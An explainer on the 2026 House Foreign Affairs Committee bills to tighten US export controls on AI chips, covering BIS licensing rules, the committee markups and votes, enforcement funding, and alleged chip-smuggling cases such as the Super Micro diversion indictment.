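# The 2026 House bills on AI chip export controls

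## How do US export controls on AI chips work, and how does Congress change them?

In 2026 the Foreign Affairs Committee of the US House of Representatives approved a series of bills meant to keep advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, out of China. The three main bills are the AI Overwatch Act, which covers chip sales to China and Congress's say over them; the Chip Security Act, which covers checks that exported chips have not been diverted; and the MATCH Act, which covers the chipmaking equipment that allied countries sell. None of the three was law on December 3, 2026. All of them would change the existing system of export controls, which are rules that forbid sending certain goods or technology abroad, or to certain buyers, without government permission. The system is based on a 2018 law, and one bureau of the Commerce Department runs most of it through regulations.

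### The chips

Training a large AI model consists mostly of multiplying big grids of numbers. An ordinary processor handles a few streams of calculation very fast, while a graphics processing unit, or GPU, does thousands of simple calculations at once. This makes GPUs well suited to AI, though engineers first designed them for video games. Running a finished model takes the same arithmetic, but its speed often depends on how quickly the chip can fetch the model's numbers from memory, so AI chips have stacks of very fast memory beside the processor. Developers connect thousands of these chips in data centers.

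Nvidia, the American company at the center of the dispute, has sold a series of such chips: the A100, then the H100, then the H200, which pairs the H100's processor with more and faster memory. The next generation is called Blackwell, and the one after that is Rubin. US regulators compare chips by "total processing performance" (TPP), which is roughly the number of trillions of operations a chip performs per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H200 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a TPP of about 15,800. The B200, a Blackwell chip, reaches about 36,000. Current rules on sales to China set a threshold between the two, at 21,000.

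### The 2018 act and the bureau that applies it

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, and Congress has delegated much of its power over exports to the president. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021) traces the peacetime system to a law of 1949. Later laws had expiry dates, and Congress often let them lapse. When it did, presidents used emergency powers to keep the controls in force, as they did for nearly all of the 24 years before 2018. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 ended this reliance on emergency powers. It has no expiry date, and it gives the president broad authority over exports of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses.

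The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the detailed rules. It keeps a list of controlled goods, each with a classification number. Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090, and computers that contain them fall under 4A090. The first digit marks the category (3 for electronics, 4 for computers). The top tier of 3A090 begins at a TPP of 4,800, less than a third of the H200's. Whether a sale needs permission depends on the goods' classification, the destination, the buyer and what the buyer will do with them.

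BIS grants permission by issuing an export license. According to Fergusson and colleagues, BIS can send an application to the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, which have 30 days to recommend approval or denial. A department that doesn't respond in that time is treated as having no objection. Disagreements go up through three interagency committees and can reach the president. For some sales BIS applies a "presumption of denial", meaning it refuses the application unless there is a strong reason to grant it. BIS stated in 2023 that it can still approve individual cases under this policy. Exporting without a required license is a crime, with penalties of up to $1 million and 20 years in prison for each violation.

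The Entity List is one of two further tools that widen the system's reach. It names foreign companies and people whose activities BIS considers contrary to US security or foreign policy. Suppliers need a license to sell controlled goods to listed companies, and often need one for ordinary goods too. Companies can avoid the list by reorganizing. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) gives the example of Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, which in 2020 sold its Honor business to a consortium backed by the Chinese government. BIS did not list Honor, and Honor resumed buying American technology.

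The other tool is the foreign direct product rule, which extends US control to certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. Without it, the chip controls would have almost no effect, because Nvidia designs its chips in the United States but relies on TSMC in Taiwan to make them. Under the rule, a server shipped from a Taiwanese factory to a Malaysian data center needs US permission on the same terms as one shipped from California.

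### The controls from 2022 to 2025

Before 2022, BIS had used the Entity List and the foreign direct product rule against Huawei. In October 2022 it moved from controlling particular companies to controlling a class of chips for China, including the A100 and H100. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, whose slower links between chips kept them just under the limits. In October 2023 BIS extended the controls to those chips by basing the limits on total processing performance and performance density instead, and it began requiring licenses for sales to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world. Nvidia then designed the H20. In December 2024 BIS restricted the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need and added 140 Chinese and China-linked companies and organizations to the Entity List. In January 2025, under the Biden administration, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide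 licensing system that sorted countries into three tiers. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule. It also began requiring licenses for the H20 that spring, then approved sales in August on terms that would give the US government 15% of the proceeds, according to the Congressional Research Service.

### One order of servers, two destinations

Suppose a data-center company in Malaysia orders a hundred AI servers, each holding eight H200 chips, from an American manufacturer. Before November 19, 2026, the manufacturer could ship them without a license if the buyer was Malaysian-owned and raised no other concern. It must now apply for a license under a Bureau of Industry and Security rule that took effect that day, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule requires a license to send advanced AI chips to Malaysia, Indonesia,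 Singapore, Thailand or Brazil because the bureau considers these countries to have a higher-than-normal risk of diversion, the illegal movement of an exported chip to a country or user that isn't allowed to have it.

Whether a license is required also depends on who owns the data center. If the buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent company is in the United States, the new requirement for Malaysia does not apply, provided the exporter files certain reports. If the ultimate parent is Chinese, the manufacturer has needed a license since 2023. After exporters asked whether that earlier requirement still applied, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed in May that it did. BIS reviews these license applications under a presumption of denial.

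The data center's customers matter too, because a Chinese company can use chips in Malaysia over the internet without importing them ("remote access"). The November rule requires a license when the exporter knows that a data center, in any country, will supply a "significant" amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's reading of the rule, puts the threshold at a combined TPP of 12 million. A hundred servers with eight H200s each come to about 12.7 million, so the Malaysian company would exceed the threshold if it rented the whole order to Chinese customers. Ninety servers would stay below it unless the company linked them to other data centers that also served such customers. An American-owned data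 center in Malaysia would face this test as well, because the exemption for American owners applies only to the five-country requirement.

BIS reviews these remote-access applications case by case and exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products. An operator that takes on Chinese customers after the chips arrive must seek a license itself. Operators that already served such customers above the threshold have until mid-February 2027, 90 days from November 19, to obtain one. The rule is interim and could still change, and BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027. Ang (2026) reports in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* that Singapore and Indonesia were reviewing the rule, while Thailand's vice minister for commerce promised closer scrutiny of data centers.

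If the Malaysian buyer later wanted to resell the servers abroad, both US and Malaysian rules would apply. US controls still cover the chips after they leave the United States, so a resale to China needs a license from BIS. Malaysia's trade ministry began requiring 30 days' notice from anyone planning to export or otherwise move American AI chips, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia tightens rules on export of US AI chips* (2025). The WTO's *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)* (2026), an entry in a register of trade restrictions, records an export licensing requirement for such chips.

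To sell the same hundred servers to a buyer in Shanghai, the manufacturer needs a license regardless of who owns the buyer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews applications for Blackwell chips with a presumption of denial. President Trump decided in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China, and in January the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for the H200. The exporter must certify, among other things, that the sale will not delay any American customer's order and that shipments of the product to China and Macau will total no more than half of those to US customers. An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample of the chips before they leave. The buyer must screen its own customers, and the sale must not break the separate rules on military users.

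The softer treatment covers only chips shipped from the United States to users in China or Macau. Applications to export an H200 to Shanghai from Taiwan, or to resell one there from Malaysia, still face a presumption of denial. So do applications to send one to a Chinese-owned data center in Malaysia. On paper, a Chinese company therefore has a better chance of getting H200s at home than at a subsidiary abroad. BIS's summary of the November rule lists no change to this policy.

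### From markup to law

A House bill to change these controls starts in the Foreign Affairs Committee, which is responsible for the subject. At a markup, members amend the bill and vote on sending it to the full House. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* describes the January 2026 markup of the AI Overwatch Act. The chair, Brian Mast, a Florida Republican, replaced the text of his bill with a version based partly on technical advice from the administration, and nobody objected. The committee rejected a Democratic amendment along party lines, then approved the bill by a wide margin.

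Committee approval does not change the law. The full House must pass the bill, the Senate must pass the same text, and the president must sign it, unless two-thirds of each chamber votes to override a veto. A bill that has not passed both chambers when a two-year Congress ends has to start again, and the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

In the Senate, the Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs handles export controls. After the Second World War, much of the industry of Europe and East Asia was in ruins and foreign buyers badly wanted American goods, so Congress kept controls partly to stop that demand from driving up prices at home. The Senate's banking committee handled the 1949 act and kept responsibility for export controls after their purpose shifted to national security. A House bill on chips therefore goes to a Senate committee with different members and priorities,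 whose chair can decline to schedule a markup.

That is one reason sponsors turn to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense bill. Congress almost always passes it, so a measure inside it does not need separate time on the Senate floor or a separate presidential signature. The Export Control Reform Act became law as part of the defense bill on August 13, 2018, after a markup on April 17 recorded in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *H.R. 5040, Export Control Reform Act of 2018* (2018). In June 2026, Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, proposed adding the text of the Chip Security Act to that year's NDAA in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026).

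A provision added to the NDAA can be dropped during final negotiations even if it has support in both parties. Leaders of the two chambers settle the final text, and by custom they seek the consent of the committees whose subjects an addition touches. Negotiators dropped a provision from the previous year's NDAA, opposed by Nvidia, that would have made chip companies offer their products to American buyers before selling abroad.

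### What a statute adds

BIS can make major changes to export controls without Congress, and can reverse them just as quickly. The 2018 act exempts the bureau's rules from the usual requirement to publish a proposal and invite comments first. The January rule on the H200 took effect the day it was published. BIS does not always write the rules itself. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), whose title uses the administration's name for AI, states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote and directed the November rule.

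A statute stays in force until Congress changes it. It can set a limit that BIS may not loosen during trade talks, and the Congressional Research Service lists writing the rules issued since 2022 into law as one way to resist pressure from China and from industry. A statute can also require BIS to act, as Huizenga's text would by giving the Commerce Department one year to issue a final rule on chip security. And it can create powers that a regulation could not, such as the AI Overwatch Act's procedure for Congress to block a license by joint resolution.

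The main objections are that Congress moves too slowly and lacks the competence to regulate chips. Nvidia releases new chips every year or two, so a performance limit written into law could be out of date before Congress revised it. At the January markup, Darrell Issa, a California Republican, complained that the bill began to make lawmakers act as a regulator and said, "Congress is not a good regulator." David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, endorsed the objection that the bill would limit the president's options in dealing with China.

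How much a statute constrains the executive branch depends on its wording and on who enforces it. BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule, which remained in the regulations from January 2025 until the November 2026 rule removed it. A statute is harder to ignore than a regulation, but BIS would still apply it, and sponsors often include a waiver. Huizenga's text would let the Commerce Secretary waive its requirements if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and conflicted with national security. The Secretary would first have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis justifying the waiver.

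## What did the House committee approve between January and April 2026?

The House Foreign Affairs Committee took up the three main bills at separate markups: the AI Overwatch Act on January 21, the Chip Security Act on March 26 and the MATCH Act on April 22. Members approved 22 measures at the April markup, eight of which would help BIS enforce existing controls through larger fines, more time, more staff or better procedures.

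### January 21: the AI Overwatch Act

The committee approved the AI Overwatch Act 42–2, with Darrell Issa voting "present" rather than for or against. Republicans Andy Barr of Kentucky and Rich McCormick of Georgia voted against it, and neither explained his vote at the meeting, according to Roll Call. Issa objected partly because he feared that a congressional review at the end of the licensing process would hold up chip production, and he suggested moving the review to the start.

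Brian Mast, the chair, answered Issa's broader complaint about Congress as a regulator by comparing chips to weapons. The committee noted in *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2026) that Congress has reviewed foreign arms sales since 1976. The comparison supports giving Congress a say, but it doesn't answer Issa's point about delay, because chips go out of date much faster than fighter jets, which governments wait years to receive.

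Democrats wanted the bill to go further. In December, Gregory Meeks of New York, the senior Democrat on the committee, had introduced a bill to ban sales of the most advanced AI chips, including the H200, to China and other countries of concern, but the committee had not taken it up. Meeks still praised Mast's bill because it would stop sales of Blackwell chips for at least two years and delay sales of the H200. Gabe Amo of Rhode Island proposed the Democratic amendment that failed along party lines, which would only have added a statement that selling H200s to China endangers US national security. Mast argued that the amendment ignored the bill's security conditions for such sales, though he had publicly told David Sacks that his own advice to Trump was not to sell the chip.

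The committee also voted 47–0 for a bill from James Moylan, Guam's Republican delegate, to commission an annual report on China's AI capabilities.

### March 26: the Chip Security Act

The committee took up the Chip Security Act, H.R. 3447, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. Accounts of the committee's vote differ. Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote, in which members call out "aye" or "no" without a count. The bill record, as reproduced in CongressDocket's *Various Measures* (2026), shows a 42–0 roll call vote, and Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act* gives the same count.

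Both accounts are almost certainly right. A House committee often approves a bill by voice first. If a member then asks for a recorded vote, the chair can postpone it and hold several roll calls together later. Govly's *Markup on Various Measures* (2026), a summary from a service that follows federal contracting, fits that sequence, reporting that members voted in favor of every measure and postponed the recorded votes. Bloomberg's report is timestamped 4:14 p.m. in Washington, a little over two hours after the scheduled start, so it may well have appeared before the roll calls. The count to cite is 42–0, which is in the bill's record.

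Most of the other measures that day dealt with subjects unrelated to chips, including foreign aid, global health, Afghan women's rights and Georgia's breakaway regions.

### April 22: the full list

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act four weeks before the April package. People often describe the bill as part of that package, but the committee's official list, *4/22/2026 Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026), does not include it. The list does include the similarly named Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which concerns rewards for whistleblowers.

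The table lists all 22 measures in the order the committee took them up. "New text" means members replaced the whole bill with another version, and "amended" means they made narrower changes.

| Bill | Sponsor | Subject | Vote | Text approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 8202 | Mackenzie (R) | Ten years to bring a case | 44–0 | Original |
| H.R. 7962 | McCormick (R) | Review of how departments settle disputes | 44–0 | Original |
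| H.R. 8169 | Wagner (R) | Faster votes on the Entity List | 44–0 | New text |
| H.R. 4505 | Kamlager-Dove (D) | More export control officers abroad | 41–3 | New text |
| H.R. 7003 | Shreve (R) | Hiring technical experts | 42–2 | Original |
| H.R. 5853 | Self (R) | Higher civil penalties | 44–0 | Original |
| H.R. 8288 | Amo (D) | Help for companies with compliance | 39–5 | Original |
| H.R. 6331 | Miller (R) | Definitions in the 2018 act | 44–0 | New text |
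| H.R. 8285 | Issa (R) | Market review of license applications | 44–0 | Original |
| H.R. 4920 | Crow (D) | New IT systems for BIS | 39–5 | New text |
| H.R. 6624 | Davidson (R) | Exports of synthetic biology data | 30–14 | New text |
| H.R. 6996 | Fine (R) | Promotion of AI exports | 37–7 | New text |
| H.R. 5543 | Bell (D) | Report on threats to the Baltic states | 41–3 | Original |
| H.R. 6058 | Huizenga (R) | Chip supply chain diplomacy | 44–0 | New text |
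| H.R. 8320 | Johnson (D) | Duties of the cyberspace ambassador | 41–2 | Original |
| H.R. 6322 | Kean (R) | Whistleblower awards | 43–1 | Amended |
| H.R. 8283 | Huizenga (R) | Copying of American AI models | 43–0 | Amended |
| H.R. 8284 | McCaul (R) | License administration | 43–1 | Amended |
| H.R. 8287 | Stanton (D) | Report on the effect of chip controls | 43–0 | Amended |
| H.R. 8036 | Baird (R) | Rule proposals from other departments | 25–19 | New text |
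| H.R. 8170 | Baumgartner (R) | MATCH Act, on chipmaking equipment | 36–8 | New text |
| H.R. 8289 | Meeks (D) | Faster license processing | 44–0 | Original |

The committee approved ten of the measures with no votes against. Two measures, on the Baltic states and the cyberspace ambassador, have little to do with exports, so it is fair to describe the package as "about 20" export control bills.

Two accounts of the package use the number 15, but for different sets of bills. The committee counted 15 Republican-led bills in *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2026); Democrats sponsored the other seven. FDD Action, a lobbying group that favors tight controls on China, endorsed 15 bills in its *Action Alert* (2026), but two of those have Democratic sponsors, and the alert leaves out the bills by McCormick and Issa. FDD Action published the alert the day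 before the markup. Members then replaced the text of nine of its 15 bills and amended three more, so its descriptions fit the approved text of H.R. 8202, H.R. 7003 and H.R. 5853 but are only a guide to the other 12.

### How large BIS is

Several of the April bills respond to a shortage of people and money at the bureau. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, described the shortage to the committee in July, in *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026), and asked for a large increase in the enforcement unit:

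| Enforcement unit | Fiscal 2026 | Request for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Positions | 299 | 669 |
| Officials stationed overseas | 25 | 65 |

The Bureau of Industry and Security requested $303 million for the whole bureau for fiscal 2026 in its *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025). It said each enforcement agent was handling an average of 26 cases and another 19 leads, far more than agents at comparable agencies. Congress provided $235 million, and the administration requested $450 million for fiscal 2027, according to Torres (2026) in *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*.

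The bureau's funded positions rose from 403 to 585 between fiscal 2013 and 2024, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. That growth was slow relative to the work the bureau had taken on. Much of the recent money went to controls on Russia after the invasion of Ukraine and to a new office for communications technology. GAO also found that the bureau had no long-term workforce plan and had last attempted a bureau-wide one in 2016, which makes it hard to judge whether 669 is the right number of enforcement positions.

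The day after the April markup, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued that new agents would bring in enough fines to cover their cost (Roll Call, *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS*, 2026). Recent totals support him: Kessler put BIS's penalties at $16 million in 2024 and $324 million in 2025, well above the enforcement unit's budget. But much of the money comes from a few cases. The settlements Kessler listed from the previous year were $252 million from Applied Materials, over chipmaking equipment, $95 million from Cadence, over chip design software, and $36 million from Bosch. All three are established companies that can pay. For AI chips, Kessler cited a criminal indictment of three people. BIS can't count on collecting much from smugglers who work through shell companies.

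The Foreign Affairs Committee can authorize BIS to hire and require it to post officers abroad, but it can't fix the staff shortage alone because the money for salaries comes mostly through the appropriations committees.

### Larger fines and a longer deadline

BIS can impose civil fines itself, without a criminal trial. The maximum per violation is now $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and BIS raises the flat amount each year for inflation. H.R. 5853, *To amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018*, would raise those limits to $1.2 million and four times the value. The change would apply only to later violations.

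For a company that illegally ships $10 million worth of AI servers, the maximum BIS fine for that violation would rise from $20 million to $40 million. If a whistleblower's information led to the case and BIS collected the full $40 million, an award of 10 to 30 percent under the separate whistleblower bill would be $4 million to $12 million.

The new flat limit of $1.2 million matters mainly for small sales. In one case that federal prosecutors in Georgia brought in March, servers cost roughly $227,000 each, based on totals in NTD's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program* (2026). Four times that is about $907,000, so the flat limit would apply to the sale of a single server. For two or more, four times the sale price would exceed the flat limit.

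Keith Self, the Texas Republican who sponsored H.R. 5853, wanted violators to face more than symbolic consequences. Kessler similarly concluded that too many companies had treated fines as a cost of doing business. A higher maximum penalty deters such companies only if BIS is willing to use it, and it does little against a reseller that dissolves once the chips have arrived.

H.R. 8202 would give the government ten years after a violation, instead of five, to bring a civil or criminal case. Diversion often takes years to discover because the exporter's paperwork can look correct even when a buyer several steps down the supply chain passes the chips on. A longer deadline would also let overworked agents keep old cases open, though witnesses and records become harder to find over time.

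### Whistleblower awards

Export violations are hard to detect from outside. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, gives the example of TSMC-made chips that ended up in Huawei's AI processors. The violation became known only after the research firm TechInsights examined a Huawei chip and told TSMC, which reported it to US authorities. By then millions of chips had gone to China. Someone inside one of the companies involved might have known much earlier.

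The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, H.R. 6322, would pay people who report export control violations. The committee approved it 43–1 in April. On May 20, 2026, the Senate passed its own version, S. 1473, without objection. That put it ahead of the three main bills at the time, though it still needed the House's approval. The two versions differed in at least one way when the House markup began. FDD Action described H.R. 6322 as offering awards only in cases worth more than $1 million, while the U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* has no minimum.

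Under the Senate's version, BIS would have 120 days to set up the program and a secure website for reports. Whistleblowers could be of any nationality, which matters because much diversion happens at warehouses and resellers outside the United States. Their information would have to be new to the government and come from their own knowledge or analysis. They could report anonymously, including through a lawyer, but the Commerce Secretary could require them to identify themselves before receiving an award.

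The Secretary would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible and, if so, to open a formal investigation. If the investigation led to a fine, the Secretary could choose to pay the informant between 10 and 30 percent of the money BIS collected. If the violator never paid, the informant would receive nothing. Two people who submitted a report together would split one award equally.

The bill normally denies awards to some of the people best placed to notice a violation: directors and officers who learn of it by handling internal reports, and employees who run compliance checks or internal audits. They can become eligible if 120 days pass after they report the problem inside the company, or if they reasonably believe that the company is obstructing an investigation or that disclosure is needed to prevent significant financial harm. The delay gives companies time to correct the problem,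 but it is also long enough for a shipment of servers to move through several countries.

An employee punished for whistleblowing could sue their employer in federal court. If they won, they would get their job back, twice their lost pay with interest, and legal costs. This would probably help people working in the United States most, since an American court order is harder to enforce against a small trading company in Asia.

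The bill would also put fines from whistleblower cases into a new fund that the Secretary could spend without further approval from Congress. The fund would pay awards and the program's costs, and once it had paid all outstanding awards, BIS could use it for other enforcement. Any money left at the end of the year, except the estimated amount needed for pending awards, would go to the Treasury. Until the first fines arrived, BIS would have to run the program from its existing budget. The 60-day deadline would also add work for agents who already have dozens of cases and leads each.

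### Officers, engineers and software

BIS posts export control officers abroad to check that controlled goods are at the location listed in the exporter's documents and that the buyer is using them as promised. The office of Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove (2026), a California Democrat, said there were 11 of these officers worldwide. Kessler's figure of 25 includes all enforcement officials stationed overseas, so the two numbers don't conflict. As introduced in 2025, Kamlager-Dove's bill, H.R. 4505, would have required at least 20 export control officers (Export Compliance Daily, *House Bill Would Add Export Control Officers at BIS*, 2025). The committee replaced that text in April before approving the bill 41–3.

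Even 20 officers could visit only a small share of the data centers that buy American chips, and one officer often covers several countries. The administration's request for 65 officials abroad appears more ambitious than the original bill, but it covers only one year. A legal minimum would also bind later administrations.

H.R. 7003 would let BIS hire semiconductor engineers, AI researchers and cybersecurity analysts outside the normal civil service rules, at pay closer to what industry offers. BIS needs these specialists to decide whether a new chip falls under the controls and to explain that decision in court. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027* describes a request for 38 specialized engineers who would do both.

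H.R. 4920 would modernize the computer systems of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). FDD Action describes the original bill as using data analysis, AI and easier data sharing to help BIS spot shell companies and suspicious trade. An example would be a newly registered company that orders far more servers than its premises could hold. Five committee members voted against the bill.

### Licenses and the Entity List

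Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican and former chair of the committee, sponsored H.R. 8284 to change how BIS issues restrictions and takes advice. BIS can privately notify a company, in an "is informed" letter, that a particular product or customer now requires a license. This lets BIS act within days, without writing a rule, but a competitor that hasn't received a letter can keep making the same sale. McCaul told the committee that the bill would turn these letters into public rules, according to the Office of Rep. Michael McCaul's *McCaul Advocates for Stronger Export Controls at Foreign Affairs Committee Markup* (2026). He also complained that BIS sent them without giving the Defense and State Departments a say.

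Publishing the restrictions would treat companies more evenly and let Congress see what BIS was doing. Smugglers and Chinese buyers would also learn which products worried the bureau. H.R. 8284 would also clarify the "presumption of denial" and open BIS's technical advisory committees to academic researchers and national security experts. McCaul said that only people from industry had served on those committees until now.

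H.R. 8169 concerns the committee of government departments that decides which companies go on the Entity List. The original text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Export Control Enforcement and Enhancement Act* (2026) would let any department on that committee propose a listing directly and get a vote within 30 days. The chair could add 15 days to gather information if the proposing department agreed. A majority could list a company, and the chair couldn't overrule the result. BIS would then apply a presumption of denial to sales involving the company, unless most of the members who had voted to list it chose a different policy.

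That procedure could have forced a decision on whether to list Honor, Huawei's former phone business, though a majority could still have voted no. The Foreign Affairs Committee replaced the bill's text and then approved it 44–0.

A similar procedure for whole regulations drew much more opposition. H.R. 8036, by James Baird of Indiana, would let the Departments of State, Defense and Energy propose export control rules to an interagency board. Commerce would lose some control over which rules are considered. According to FDD Action, the original version gave the board 30 days to vote. The committee approved the bill 25–19, the closest vote of the day.

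### Protecting American models and promoting exports

Two of the April bills deal more with AI itself than with chips. One of them, H.R. 8283, is aimed at foreign companies that use a technique called distillation on closed American models without permission. In distillation, a company sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. It can copy much of a rival's model this way without obtaining its files. The technique is common and often legitimate. The bill's original text calls unauthorized use a "model extraction attack" and distinguishes it from training that the owner's terms allow.

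The bill would require the government to assess such attacks, publish a list of those responsible and authorize sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. Supporters believe it complements the chip controls, because a Chinese developer that can learn from an American model's answers needs less computing power to catch up. The committee approved it 43–0. The next day, the White House science office issued a memorandum on the same problem.

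H.R. 6996, by Randy Fine, a Florida Republican, is meant to promote exports. It would use diplomacy and groups of companies that bid together to help American companies sell complete AI systems, including chips, software and data-center equipment, to trusted countries. Supporters argue that countries unable to buy American systems may buy Chinese ones. The committee approved the bill 37–7, with more votes against it than against any of the eight enforcement bills.

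The main subjects of debate in April included the effect on American business and BIS's capacity and leadership, according to Govly. The package contained several concessions to exporters. Meeks's H.R. 8289 would speed up license decisions, Amo's H.R. 8288 would help companies comply, and Issa's H.R. 8285 would have the government consider the competitive market when it reviews certain applications. McCaul argued that the MATCH Act would help American firms by binding foreign toolmakers to the same limits, because American toolmakers already bear the cost of the controls while their foreign rivals sell to the Chinese customers they gave up. Eight members voted against that bill. Bloomberg Law's *AI Export Control Measures Aimed at China Gain Steam in US House* (2026) predicted further objections from the White House and from industry, which had already raised concerns about new limits on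 chipmaking tools.

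## How do restricted chips reach China, and how many?

Most known smuggling of AI chips begins with a sale that looks legal. An American company sells servers to a buyer in a third country, usually in Southeast Asia, and the buyer or its brokers send them on to China without a license. Dealers in China can then sell the chips openly, because Chinese law does not forbid it. Published estimates put the number of chips smuggled through the end of 2025 at several hundred thousand, with wide margins of error, and courts have confirmed only a small part of that.

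### How a diversion works

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, modeled two smuggling routes in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). In the first, shell companies buy fairly small numbers of chips from resellers in various countries and re-export them, sometimes labeled as tea or toys. In the second, smugglers set up a working cloud company abroad, buy large volumes directly from server builders or chipmakers, and send part of each purchase to China. The second route is harder to detect because a working cloud company with real data centers can order thousands of chips without looking suspicious.

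Smugglers make large profits. Smuggled servers can sell in China for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing power. CNAS calculated that smugglers probably made $140 million from three reported cases, at a time when BIS was spending about $55 million a year on enforcement.

An indictment that became public on March 19, 2026 describes one scheme in detail. Federal prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member of the server maker Super Micro; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker whom they call a "fixer". The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* sets out the alleged steps:

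1. Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They told executives of a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call "Company-1", to order servers as if for itself.
2. The defendants and those executives prepared false records naming Company-1 as the end user.
3. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan, and delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in Southeast Asia.
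4. A logistics company repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China.
5. The defendants filled Company-1's storage sites with thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working replicas for inspectors to look at.

A seller's own checks are weak when senior colleagues want the sale to go through. Super Micro's compliance team became suspicious as Company-1's orders grew, and it put holds on shipments and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted, and that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases to make Company-1's data-center space look big enough. KION, a California television station, reported that Sun sent one auditor photos and videos of the dummies while the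 auditor was out being entertained at Company-1's expense.

Chipmakers also inspect some large orders, but they may not inspect small ones. A broker who called himself William arranged a $120 million purchase of servers with 2,400 H100s, which was large enough to trigger a mandatory site visit by Nvidia staff. Epoch AI still counts those chips among the reported diversions.

BIS did its own check on Company-1 in December 2025, about seven months after the largest shipments that prosecutors describe. Before the visit, Sun and another broker allegedly loosened labels and serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and attached them to the replicas. An inspector who only compares stickers with a list could miss this, but switching on a sample of the machines would have exposed it.

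The November 2026 license requirement for five countries adds an official review before such an order ships. It would have covered Company-1 if the company was in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia or Thailand, but prosecutors have identified only its region. BIS reviewers would have received the same false leases and end-user papers as the auditors, so the review helps only if someone checks those papers against independent evidence, such as a data center's power supply.

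### What prosecutors have charged and proved

Sun pleaded guilty in Manhattan on October 8, 2026 (Freifeld, 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). He admitted obstruction of justice and three conspiracies: to violate export controls, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and his trial has moved from November to March 2027 (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. Super Micro is not a defendant, and its chief executive, Charles Liang, said the three men had deceived the company.

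Sun's plea establishes his own guilt but not Liaw's, and it doesn't prove the full dollar amount. Company-1 bought $2.5 billion of servers from Super Micro in 2024 and 2025, and news reports often describe all of them as smuggled. Prosecutors specifically allege that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, and more generally that most of the rest did too.

By November 17, 2026, the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations, according to the Department of Justice (2026). In *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the department announced charges against four US residents in a Florida case. In *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*, it accused three people of seeking millions of dollars' worth of chips from a California company to ship through Thailand.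 Federal authorities arrested the owner of a California technology company for allegedly smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*.

Singapore is also prosecuting three men for fraud over $390 million worth of servers, according to Chambers' *Singapore Fraud Prosecution Linked to Export Of Servers Allegedly Involving Nvidia Chips*. A fraud conviction would not by itself prove that the servers reached China.

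### Megaspeed

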